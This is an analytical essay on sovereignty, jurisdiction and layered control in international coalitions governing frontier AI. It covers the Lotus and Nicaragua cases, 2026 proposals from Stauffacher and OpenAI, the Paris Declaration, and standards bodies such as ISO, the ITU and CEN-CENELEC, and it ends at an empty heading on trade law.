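# Sovereignty and layered control in international coalitions governing frontier AI

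## Sovereignty and the cross-border reach of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies build them, and governments increasingly want a say in how, because the same abilities could help someone design a weapon or break into a power grid. But a government can mostly enforce its rules only within its own borders, and a company, its machines and its customers are often in different countries. One response is a coalition of states, sometimes joined by firms, that agrees on common rules for frontier AI without including every state. This raises two problems of sovereignty, because members have to give up some freedom of action and the coalition has to deal with states that never joined.

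### From chip to user

A model's core is its weights, a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts during training to improve the model's outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and a copy is only a large file. Training takes compute, which can mean either the chips and data centres or the amount of calculation they perform. Engineers count that calculation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic.

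One company designs the chips used to train a frontier model, and another fabricates them. A data-centre operator installs thousands of them, and a developer trains the model on them. Customers then access the model over the internet, unless the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

This supply chain is concentrated in very few places. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, reports that Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips. The United States hosts around 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent, and everyone else roughly 10 per cent, mostly in Europe. Only 32 countries have data centres built for AI, and the other 160 or so depend on foreign ones. A parliament in one of those 160 countries can regulate how people at home use a model but has no domestic training run to regulate.

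### What international law lets a state do

In international law, sovereignty is a state's legal authority over its own territory and its freedom from rules it has not accepted.

In August 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed it to try him. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, disagreed. The judges reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own will, through treaties or generally accepted usage, so restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed.

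Under the same judgment, a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. But within its own territory, it has broad discretion to apply its laws to things people did abroad, and Turkey could treat deaths aboard a Turkish ship as an effect felt on Turkish territory.

*Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) gives the standard terms for the kinds of jurisdiction. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules, adjudicative jurisdiction its authority to decide disputes, and enforcement jurisdiction its authority to make people comply. A government can often make rules for conduct abroad (extraterritorial rules), but it cannot send its police there to collect evidence.

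Many lawyers now read the Lotus judgment more narrowly and expect a state to show a recognised link to conduct abroad, such as effects on its territory, before legislating on it. Many links qualify, and according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, several states will often have authority over the same conduct, with no rule in customary law for deciding whose claim comes first.

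The second case concerns interference. Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter restrains the United Nations itself, though people often cite it as the ban on meddling in another country's affairs. It keeps the organisation out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which covers threats to peace. The ban between states comes from customary international law. The International Court of Justice (1986) defined it when Nicaragua sued the United States for backing the contra rebels. Intervention is unlawful when one state coerces another over choices that the other state is entitled to make freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Arming and financing the rebels clearly met this definition.

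In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice could not regard US economic pressure on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. The United States had stopped its aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and declared a trade embargo. The Court addressed the point in one sentence that covered only these measures, so the ruling does not permit economic coercion in general. A treaty can also prohibit such measures, and the judges held by twelve votes to three that the same embargo broke a 1956 friendship treaty. Still, a state that refuses to sell something to another state in order to change its policy starts from a fairly strong legal position, which matters for any coalition whose members make AI chips.

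The Court also reasoned that a government exercises its sovereignty when it accepts limits on its domestic policy, because the power to accept a limit is part of being sovereign. Nicaragua's military build-up broke no law, since international law limits a state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted. By the same logic, no general rule limits the capability of the models that a state may allow companies to train on its soil.

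A coalition cannot supply the missing rule for outsiders either. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no obligation for a third state unless that state expressly accepts it in writing. Customary law can bind states that signed nothing, but it requires a settled practice that states believe is legally required, and governments have dealt with frontier AI for only a few years. The Security Council can also bind states under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but the United States and China, which together hold most of the world's AI compute, can each veto such a resolution.

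### Three senses of sovereignty

Sovereignty over AI can mean legal independence, the subject of those two cases. It can also mean the power to regulate at home, such as deciding which models hospitals may use or what a developer must disclose, without having to match foreign rules. A third meaning, usually called "AI sovereignty", is technological self-reliance, the ability to run AI with domestic chips, data and staff.

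A country can easily have legal independence without self-reliance or full freedom to regulate. One that imports all its chips and models is as independent in law as the United States and may ban any product, but it has no self-reliance in AI. A country that signs a treaty with inspections keeps its legal independence, as the Nicaragua judgment makes clear, but has less freedom to regulate.

Governments guard that freedom closely wherever security is involved. Wilton Park's *Sovereignty* (2026), from the report of a March meeting on cyber regulation, attributes this to political pressure on officials, whose citizens expect their own government to answer for national and economic security. The suggested remedy is a shared menu of requirements from which each government picks, with around eighty per cent similar everywhere and the rest fitted to local conditions. Frontier AI raises the same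 concerns as cyber regulation, and I expect governments to be at least as reluctant to give up control over it.

In the separate debate over self-reliance, *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) defines AI sovereignty as domestic control over the data, compute, talent and energy that AI requires. In the strong form, all of these come from home, while in the weak form, trusted allies may control some of them.

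The case for the strong form is mostly that foreign suppliers are unreliable. Frazier opposes the strong form but sets out the reasons for it fairly. In its last weeks, the Biden administration issued a rule capping chip sales to most of the world, which showed buyers that Washington could ration their supply. (The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.) Canada grew wary of buying fighter jets that it would have to send to the United States for servicing. Models also perform worse in Thai or Punjabi than in English, which gives speakers of those languages a reason to build their own datasets. Song and colleagues add that a state needs some domestic compute to keep health care and national security running if it loses access to foreign compute.

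Frazier objects that when many states reason this way at once, security agencies decide who may develop AI, and the huge cost of chips and data centres favours large firms with state backing. Military projects then take the money and talent, leaving what remains for medicine, climate research and open-source work. Governments also see each other's precautions as preparation for conflict, so they cooperate less and create the rivalry they feared. He would rather governments put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, say 5 per cent, into public-interest research. More ambitiously, he proposes agreements under which states share technology by default and accept inspections in return for more advanced technology.

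Frazier infers this forecast from incentives and offers little measurement to support it. One of his own examples counts against it, since he describes the French company Mistral both as a state-backed national champion and as one of the open-source efforts that such backing endangers. He also expects dependence on foreign suppliers to fade in the long run, whereas Song and colleagues think most states will never be able to build frontier infrastructure. The compute figures support Song and colleagues, and even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories. Nearly all states can in practice choose only between kinds of dependence, so Song and colleagues redefine sovereignty as "agency and choice" within it. They also warn about companies that sell "sovereignty as a service", local clouds that look like autonomy while deepening the customer's dependence.

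### One model, four states

Suppose a firm headquartered in state A trains a model in a data centre in state B, on chips made in state C, and sells access to users in state D. The table shows what each state can do alone if it has passed the necessary laws.

| State | Can inspect | Can stop | Can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (firm's home) | The firm's offices, staff and records in A | Training or release, by an order to the firm | The firm and its managers, including for conduct abroad |
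| B (data centre) | The building, the machines and the data on them | Any training run on its soil | The data-centre operator, and the firm for what it does in B |
| C (chip factory) | The factory and its sales records | Future chip exports | The chip maker and exporters in C |
| D (users) | Local offices and local use of the model | Sale and use in D | The firm, as far as it has people or assets in D |

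Suppose officials in D suspect that the model can help its users break into banks. They want to see the firm's test records, which are in A, and examine the weights, which are in B. They can make disclosure a condition of sale, but if the firm leaves the market instead, they learn nothing and the model keeps running elsewhere. They cannot send investigators to B uninvited. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice refused to recognise a right to intervene on another state's territory to secure evidence, and it later quoted that ruling with approval in its Nicaragua judgment. State A can order its own firm to hand over the records, but its agents also need permission to enter the data centre in B.

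Stopping the model is harder than inspecting it. B can close the data centre, but the firm can start again in another country if it has kept a copy of the weights. A can order the firm to delete every copy it holds, but this doesn't affect copies that someone has stolen or the firm has already published. C can refuse the next shipment of chips, but those already in B will keep working.

Turkey was able to try the French officer because his ship had docked at Constantinople. D, by contrast, may have good legal authority to pass a law against harmful effects on its territory but have nobody to arrest and no bank account to seize, so it needs help from A. The two states may also give the firm conflicting orders. A might forbid the firm to show its weights to foreigners, on security grounds, while D demands to see them, and customary international law doesn't settle which order prevails.

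Self-reliance would simplify part of this. If the firm, data centre, chips and users were all in A, A's government could inspect and stop everything by itself. But people in D could still suffer from an attack that somebody in A carried out with the model, and D would have lost the influence it had as a customer.

### Layered control

Layered control is an arrangement in which a coalition, its member governments and firms each hold defined powers over the same AI system. The literature has no settled definition of the term. "Layer" here means a level of authority, but Song and colleagues and many others use the word for the parts of the technology, from energy and chips up to applications.

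In the example, A, B and D might agree through a coalition on which tests a model must pass and whose results they will all accept. The firm would run the tests and keep the records. Inspectors from B's government would enter the data centre in B, and A's regulator would deal with the firm's headquarters, so no official would need to act on foreign soil without permission. D would give up some freedom to write its own tests in exchange for information it could not have obtained alone.

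All of this depends on A and B having agreed. If A stays out, D may suffer harm from a model that it does not regulate, made under rules in which it had no say, and neither D nor the coalition can bind A without A's consent. D has reason to be careful about wanting to change that principle, since it also protects D from rules that A and its allies might write. The coalition can try to persuade A, offer it something, or put pressure on it by withholding chips or customers. The Nicaragua judgment permits more of this pressure than the language of non-intervention might suggest.

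## How control is divided among coalition, government and firm

Control of a frontier model includes at least five powers: to write the rules it must meet, test it, license or forbid it, stop it in an emergency, and punish breaches. A coalition, a government or a firm could hold each power alone or share it with the others.

Writing rules, testing models, stopping them and punishing firms require different powers. A coalition's members must agree on a rule, which can take months. Testing a model requires skilled staff and access to it. Stopping one requires control of the machines or legal power over the people who run them, and there may be only hours to act. Punishing a firm requires a court with power over its managers or money. A coalition usually has no police or courts of its own, so it can write rules far more easily than it can stop a model or punish a firm.

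Three sets of proposals and promises from 2026 divide these decisions quite differently: a policy paper from a Geneva foundation, a series of proposals from OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), and a declaration that governments and AI companies signed in Paris in November.

### A treaty for extreme risks only

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a Geneva paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) argues that governments keep trying to coordinate on "AI" as a whole when their national systems conflict at only a few points. He proposes a binding treaty for those points and much looser arrangements for the rest. He models this on banking regulation after the 2008 crisis, when states agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system.

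The treaty would cover loss of human control over the most advanced systems and misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply only to models above a threshold that combines training compute of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOPs with demonstrated capability well beyond the earlier state of the art. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10²⁵ FLOPs, so the treaty's compute threshold would be ten to a hundred times as high.

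Voluntary technical cooperation comes next. States and developers would share methods for evaluation and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), use common formats for incident reports and model documentation, and recognise each other's conformity assessments. Stauffacher would base this work in the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency). He expects states and firms to join because incompatible requirements cost them money.

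States would keep control over everything else. Each would decide how people may deploy AI on its territory, what content is lawful, where data must stay, what the government buys and which industries it supports. He compares the resulting variety to federalism and thinks this variety would show which approaches work.

Stauffacher also divides "sovereign AI" into control over data centres and cloud services, the ambition to train frontier models domestically, and the right to set national rules. He argues that control over infrastructure is mostly about resilience and is compatible with international cooperation. Most of the friction comes from the other two, because a state racing to build its own frontier model has less reason to accept outside safety limits, and separate national rules fragment markets.

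Stauffacher argues that the treaty would take away little sovereignty because no country's development suffers from a promise to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country's development. This is true of the promise but much less true of the means of enforcing it. A government can readily agree that no model on its soil should escape human control. It would give up some sovereignty if it let foreigners examine its data centres or halted a training run that a rival might continue. Stauffacher doesn't say who would carry out inspections, order a halt, license models above the threshold or punish breaches.

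He does assign review of the threshold to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on a fixed schedule. This leaves open whether a new threshold would bind states that had ratified the old one. If it would, the panel could extend the treaty to models that a government never agreed to cover. If each state had to approve the change, the threshold could fall years behind the technology.

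The treaty's compute threshold would need regular changes, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and two years later a competitor needs only a fifth as much. The later model, at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, is just as dangerous but falls outside the treaty. The capability condition has a similar gap, because "well beyond the prior state of the art", taken literally, applies to the first firm to reach a dangerous capability but not to the firms that catch up. A fixed list of dangerous capabilities would work better.

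Stauffacher acknowledges that the plan also assumes outsiders can identify civilian data centres. In June 2026 attackers struck data centres in the Gulf on the grounds that the centres supported one side's military operations, and banking, payments and transport failed in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. Capable models are also moving onto smaller devices, which no one can supervise by watching a few large sites.

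Most states would want something in return for signing. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI reported that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives. Stauffacher cites that figure and expects most nations to reject limits that look like the leaders "pulling up the ladder". So he ties the treaty to access: help with adapting open models to local needs, shared regional computing, and public money for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology, though many in the Global South think that promise has largely not been kept. The offer fits the safety rules only while open models stay below the threshold, because nobody can switch off weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

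### OpenAI's proposals, May to July 2026

OpenAI's executives called for an international body several times in under two months, but the membership and powers they proposed varied.

On 13 May, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested to reporters in Washington a global AI governance body that the United States would lead and China could join (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). He likened it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. One way to build it would be to link the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, with other countries' AI safety institutes.

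This would be a modest start, since linked institutes can compare tests without a treaty. Lehane also wanted the United States to require government evaluation of the most advanced models, so that officials could test them in a classified setting. The international body would set standards. The White House, however, was preparing an order that favoured voluntary review, and its officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

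On 8 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a much stronger power. In *Built for broad benefit*, they wrote that an international organisation should help coordinate the leading AI efforts and make joint action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They did not explain who would decide that a slowdown was needed, or whether the organisation would order one or just bring governments together to agree on it. Only the power to order a slowdown would transfer sovereignty, and that transfer would be large. Who decides matters because the post also sets out OpenAI's aim of automating much of its research by March 2028, and a firm with that aim might judge the need for a slowdown differently from a government worried about the results.

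At the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, Altman called for an "international forum" in which countries would draw up guardrails, and said technology companies should not be left to handle AI safety alone (WGAU, 2026). He gave more detail in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set accepted standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. Altman also wanted it to act as a "governance mechanism over the labs" and restrain unsafe racing between them.

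The emphasis had moved from slowing development to rewarding compliance. A slowdown binds countries where firms train frontier models, above all the United States and China, whereas the reward matters most to countries without such models. China has leading models and would lose little if the forum refused it American ones, so the July plan gives it much less reason to comply than it gives Norway. Altman's comparisons suggest that he still hoped rivals would join, since he pointed out that the IAEA worked through the Cold War.

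A US-led forum would also depend on a promise of continued access to models, which Altman cannot make. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company briefly had to withdraw both models. It restored Fable 5 around the time Altman's article appeared. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told SecurityWeek that the episode showed how Europe or Canada "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lose access to advanced models. Washington could still cut off a country that followed every rule of the forum, unless the United States agreed to limit its export controls for members in good standing.

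Compliance is harder to check in AI than in the industries Altman cites. Inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but SiliconANGLE points out that outsiders see very little of what happens inside a data centre during training. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wanted the G7 to accept the companies' offer of help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for something closer to the US aviation regulator, which prescribes more than Altman's forum would.

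### What the signatories promised in Paris

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about fifty people, in Paris and by video, including heads of government, AI executives and researchers. The Élysée calls the resulting text the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. The quoted phrase is the text's most important for sovereignty because it leaves the choice of standards to national authorities, and no international body can impose one on them. The word "recognized" also lets a government adopt a standard from abroad without writing its own.

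The duties vary by group, and so does the strength of the verbs:

- Governments, researchers and developers together commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and put them in a shared public repository, and they commit to sharing information and building early-warning systems.
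- Governments commit to offering whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. On liability for large-scale damage, including harm across borders, they merely "recognize the need" for laws that make responsibilities clear.
- Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to mechanisms that can shut down operations within their control, including during training and internal use. They also commit to work on a governance structure with independent oversight. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing arrangements. They acknowledge the danger when people strip the safeguards out of a model, but promise no particular step against it.
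- Researchers take on no duties beyond the joint ones.

The shutdown promise covers models that a firm uses only internally, which a law on the sale of models would not. It also covers training runs, which can cause trouble before there is a product to regulate. But because it applies only to operations "within their control", it leaves out stolen copies and weights that the firm has published.

Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri). The Dutch government lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the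 United Kingdom, and nine companies, leaving out Sakana AI.

The Canadian list of states is probably right. The three extra countries all appear in the French presidency's attendee list, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reproduced, so someone may have mistaken attendees for signatories. elbalad.news' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said his country had decided not to sign because nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage. For the United Kingdom, 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that the prime minister joined the call but does not mention a signature. The declaration remains open to other signatories.

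The copies also differ slightly in wording. The French and Dutch copies include verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada omits the word. The difference doesn't affect the specific commitments, but verification is the part of any agreement that most directly involves inspection by outsiders.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, but the US government has the most power over them.

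The pact is voluntary. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* notes that it contains no sanctions or binding deadlines and gives no international authority the power to order a suspension. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow them up. His objection is central because the value of the pact's promise to comply with national standards depends on the quality of those standards.

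### The five decisions compared

The table shows who would hold each decision. OpenAI's column combines its versions and gives the month of each.

| Decision | Stauffacher | OpenAI | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rule | States by treaty for extreme risks; each state for the rest | A US-led international body (May, July) | National authorities, which can write a standard or recognise one |
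| Test the model | Nobody named; safety institutes share methods | US government evaluators (May); the forum's experts analyse risks (July) | Developers and, "where appropriate", independent evaluators |
| License or forbid it | Nobody named above the threshold; each state below it | Nobody named for models; the forum controls access for members (July) | Each state, under whatever law it has |
| Stop it in an emergency | Nobody named | An international organisation helps slow development (June); nobody named for a single model | The developer, for operations within its control |
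| Punish a breach | Nobody named | The forum, by withholding access (July) | Each state, under whatever law it has |

Writing rules is the easiest decision to place in the table, and that row has entries in all three columns. The rows on stopping and punishing have far fewer entries. Leaving those gaps may be tactful in a first proposal, since governments can agree on an aim before they argue about who enforces it, but it also means that most of the conflict over sovereignty is still to come.

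In the earlier example, a firm from state A trained a model in B on chips from C and sold it in D, where officials suspect that it can help people break into banks. Under Stauffacher's treaty, much depends on the size of the training run. At 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the treaty doesn't cover the model, and D has only its own law and whatever incident reports others choose to share. At 5 × 10²⁶, if the model also has correspondingly new capabilities, the treaty covers cyber misuse. A and B would then have obligations to D if they had ratified it, but nobody has drafted the terms that would define those obligations. D's negotiators should ask for a test before release and a right to see the result.

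If experts from Altman's forum examined the model, D could learn about the danger without sending anyone into B. But if D then banned the model, the forum would have to decide whether a member that rejects an approved product is still following the rules. And if A led the forum, D would be asking the firm's home government to act against the firm.

The Paris Declaration is the easiest to apply because real countries already stand in these positions. The Netherlands is roughly D, since it and OpenAI both signed but OpenAI's home state did not. Dutch officials can ask OpenAI to disclose risks, as it promised, and once the signatories have built the shared repository, they can look up evaluation results there. They could also set a standard and tell OpenAI that it had promised to comply. The company might reply that the "competent" authority is American, since the declaration leaves open whether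 competence belongs to the state of the firm, the data centre or the users. Because the declaration is voluntary, no court could settle the dispute. If the Dutch wanted the model stopped everywhere, they would have to ask OpenAI to use its shutdown mechanism.

C has nothing to do in any of the three schemes, although it alone can refuse the next shipment of chips.

### Where the layers fail

Some dangers go unchecked because each level assumes that another has dealt with them. Suppose the coalition writes a test for cyberattacks, A's institute runs it in English, and D accepts the result to spare the firm a second test. Each has done its part, but nobody has checked whether the model gives more dangerous answers in D's language. D could accept A's result and still run a short test of its own, which would take fairly little work but require staff who know how to do it. Stauffacher notes that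 most developing countries have no dedicated AI regulator.

That shortage also leaves standards unenforced. If a signatory of the Paris Declaration has no competent authority, the firm's promise to comply with that authority's standards has no effect there. Having an authority may not be enough either, because B earns money from the data centre while D bears the losses from a bank attack. B therefore has little reason to be strict and some reason to be slow. A coalition could check how well its members regulate, but none of the three schemes provides for that.

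Layering also fails when A and D give the firm conflicting orders, which might happen over showing its weights or keeping its model available. Hospitals in D might rely on the model, and D's law might require the firm to keep it running while A orders the firm to cut off foreign users. The firm will probably obey A, where it has its headquarters and most of its staff. Anthropic withdrew its models under the US order in June. In practice, the home state then has control. A coalition could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance whose order prevails and how much notice foreign customers get, but A would have to accept a limit on its own security powers, and it has the least to gain from doing so.

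Overlap between layers also helps because one layer can catch what another has missed. Suppose the firm, A's institute and an independent evaluator each fail to spot one dangerous model in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same dangerous model only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). This is a strong argument for letting several bodies test the same model, even if they duplicate some work.

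The calculation depends on the mistakes being unrelated. If all three use the same questions, or rely on records that the firm selected, they could miss almost the same models, and the failure rate would stay near 20 per cent. The common evaluation framework in the Paris Declaration would make results easier to compare but could also lead every evaluator to miss the same problems. Mutual recognition removes the second test altogether. A sensible compromise would be a shared core of tests, with each institute free to add its own. Diario Huarpe describes a related dispute in which researchers want to examine models in depth and companies answer that too much openness would expose weaknesses or sensitive data. For now the developers keep operational control of the checks, so an evaluator may see only what the firm chooses to show.

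An emergency stop is easier to back up, in principle. The firm has the shutdown mechanism, and if it hesitates, B's government can close the data centre without crossing a border. But B would need a law that lets its officials do this at short notice, and someone on site who knows which machines are running the model.

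## Voluntary standards and the bodies that write them

Under the Paris Declaration, AI companies promise to follow safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. Few countries have the staff to write such standards alone, so most will have to recognise somebody else's. A standard is an agreed technical or organisational specification, and it is voluntary unless a law, treaty or contract makes it binding. Governments have let committees of specialists write tens of thousands of them, on subjects from screw threads to bank cards, partly because a government can ignore any standard it dislikes.

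### Who writes and who votes

European governments founded the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 1865 so that their telegraph networks could connect. It now has 194 member states and makes two kinds of rule. The Radio Regulations are a treaty, binding on all member states, that allocates radio frequencies to uses such as broadcasting, aviation and satellites. States revise it every three or four years. ITU-T Recommendations are voluntary technical specifications, such as the H.264 format that compresses much of the world's video. Companies can join the ITU and help write the Recommendations.

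States accept binding rules for radio because signals cross borders, and a country that ignores them can expect interference with its own broadcasts. Even so, Article 48 of the ITU's constitution leaves members "their entire freedom" over military radio installations, though they must prevent harmful interference so far as possible. Governments would probably want a similar military exemption in an agreement on frontier AI, which would leave some of the most dangerous uses outside the agreement.

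The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have national standards bodies as members, one per country. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, put the membership at 165 countries. A national body may be a private association, as in Germany, or a government agency, as in China. Companies, charities and independent experts have to work through their national body, which sets its own admission rules.

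A new ISO standard needs the support of two-thirds of the committee members who vote on the proposal, and four or five countries must promise to send experts. A working group writes the draft and the committee comments on it. National bodies then have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count. If the only voters are thirty participating members and 21 vote in favour, the draft meets the first condition but fails because the nine votes against are 30 percent of the total. A country that loses such a vote gives up very little, since its national body need not adopt the standard and its parliament need not refer to it in law.

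The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core protocols, has no formal membership. Anyone can join its mailing lists or attend its three meetings a year, and people take part as individuals even when an employer pays for the trip. The chair of a working group decides whether the group has reached "rough consensus", without counting votes, and the group prefers designs that already run in working software. No law requires anyone to use the resulting protocols, but manufacturers do because a device that ignores them cannot communicate with the others.

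| Body | Members | How it decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 194 states; companies and universities can also join | States negotiate the treaties; members approve Recommendations, usually by consensus | The Radio Regulations bind states; ITU-T Recommendations do not |
| ISO and IEC | One national body per country | Ballots of national bodies | None, unless a law or contract adopts the standard |
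| IETF | Individuals, with no formal membership | Rough consensus, which the group's chair judges | None, unless a law or contract adopts the standard |

Government backing does not guarantee that a standard will spread. In the 1980s many governments supported ISO's design for connecting computer networks, which ISO committees had planned before anyone could test it at scale. Mueller and Yoo recount that the design proved far too complicated, and the internet came to run on the IETF's simpler protocols.

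### One standard from request to law

ISO and IEC have had a joint committee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, since 2017. Its best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023. The standard describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for its AI work, assess risks and effects on people, and correct failures. An outside certifier can audit the organisation against it. The certificate covers the organisation's procedures and does not show that any particular model is safe.

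Article 17 of the European Union's AI Act requires a quality management system from providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those companies use to screen job applicants or governments use at the border. The European Commission judged the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system differed from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. The Act uses the word for harm to people's health, safety and rights, which a company can cause even when it manages risks to its own objectives very well.

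Europe wrote its own standard, EN 18286. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, for standards on high-risk AI. Their joint committee, JTC 21, assigned EN 18286 to a working group led by Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms. Commission officials attended to explain the law but could not vote and did not draft the standard.

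The committee had a full draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), by October 2025. National bodies then opened it for public comment. In Germany, DIN (2026) accepted comments until 20 April and charged at least €149.80 for a copy of the draft. After the national bodies approved the text, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July.

At that point the standard had no legal effect under the AI Act. The Commission first had to check it against the Act and then publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert dates the publication to 14 October 2026. A provider that follows the standard now has a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements it covers, which means authorities must assume the provider complies unless they can show otherwise.

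CEN and CENELEC require their national members to issue each European standard unchanged and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Estonia's standards body, EVS, therefore offers EN 18286 as EVS-EN 18286. The United Kingdom's standards body, BSI, stayed in CEN and CENELEC after the country left the EU, so British firms can buy the same text under the designation *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026). The AI Act's presumption of conformity has no force in British law, but an exporter can use the standard to prepare for the European market.

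Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product or organisation meets a standard. For most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, providers assess themselves. A provider of biometric systems may do so only if it has applied harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission requested for this purpose) or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise an independent body has to examine the system. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), some manufacturers wanted to take a product out of the high-risk category by following harmonised standards and assessing it themselves, but the Commission's draft guidelines ruled this out.

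Public authorities keep the legal power throughout. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and a member state or the European Parliament can object to one later. Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can also write its own specifications if the committees fail. A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way.

The committees were private and could not bind anybody, but their delays helped hold up part of a law that was already in force. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and another in August. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, lists the missing standards among the reasons legislators postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

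### Accepting another country's tests

Even when two countries use the same standard, each may insist on doing its own product tests. Under mutual recognition, each accepts the other's tests or certificates. Governments often agree to less than the name implies. In their 1998 agreement, the European Union and the United States both kept their own product requirements, but a US laboratory could certify that equipment met the European ones. The arrangement worked for telecoms equipment but stalled for electrical safety, largely because the US workplace safety agency would not give up its authority to approve laboratories.

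This version suits a state that wants to keep its own rules. In the earlier example, the firm had its headquarters in A and its users in D. Officials in D could write their own test of whether the firm's model helps with attacks on banks, and A's institute could run it. D would keep control of the requirement without sending anyone abroad, but it would have to trust A's institute.

Such trust depends on countries being able to evaluate models and verify compliance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries on public information and found that most had fairly good institutions for governing AI but were weaker at both of these tasks. Evaluators of AI models still disagree about methods, whereas laboratories that test electrical goods agree on how to measure voltage. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* records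 general agreement at one of its workshops that countries needed to collaborate more on evaluation methods.

### The weight of trade law

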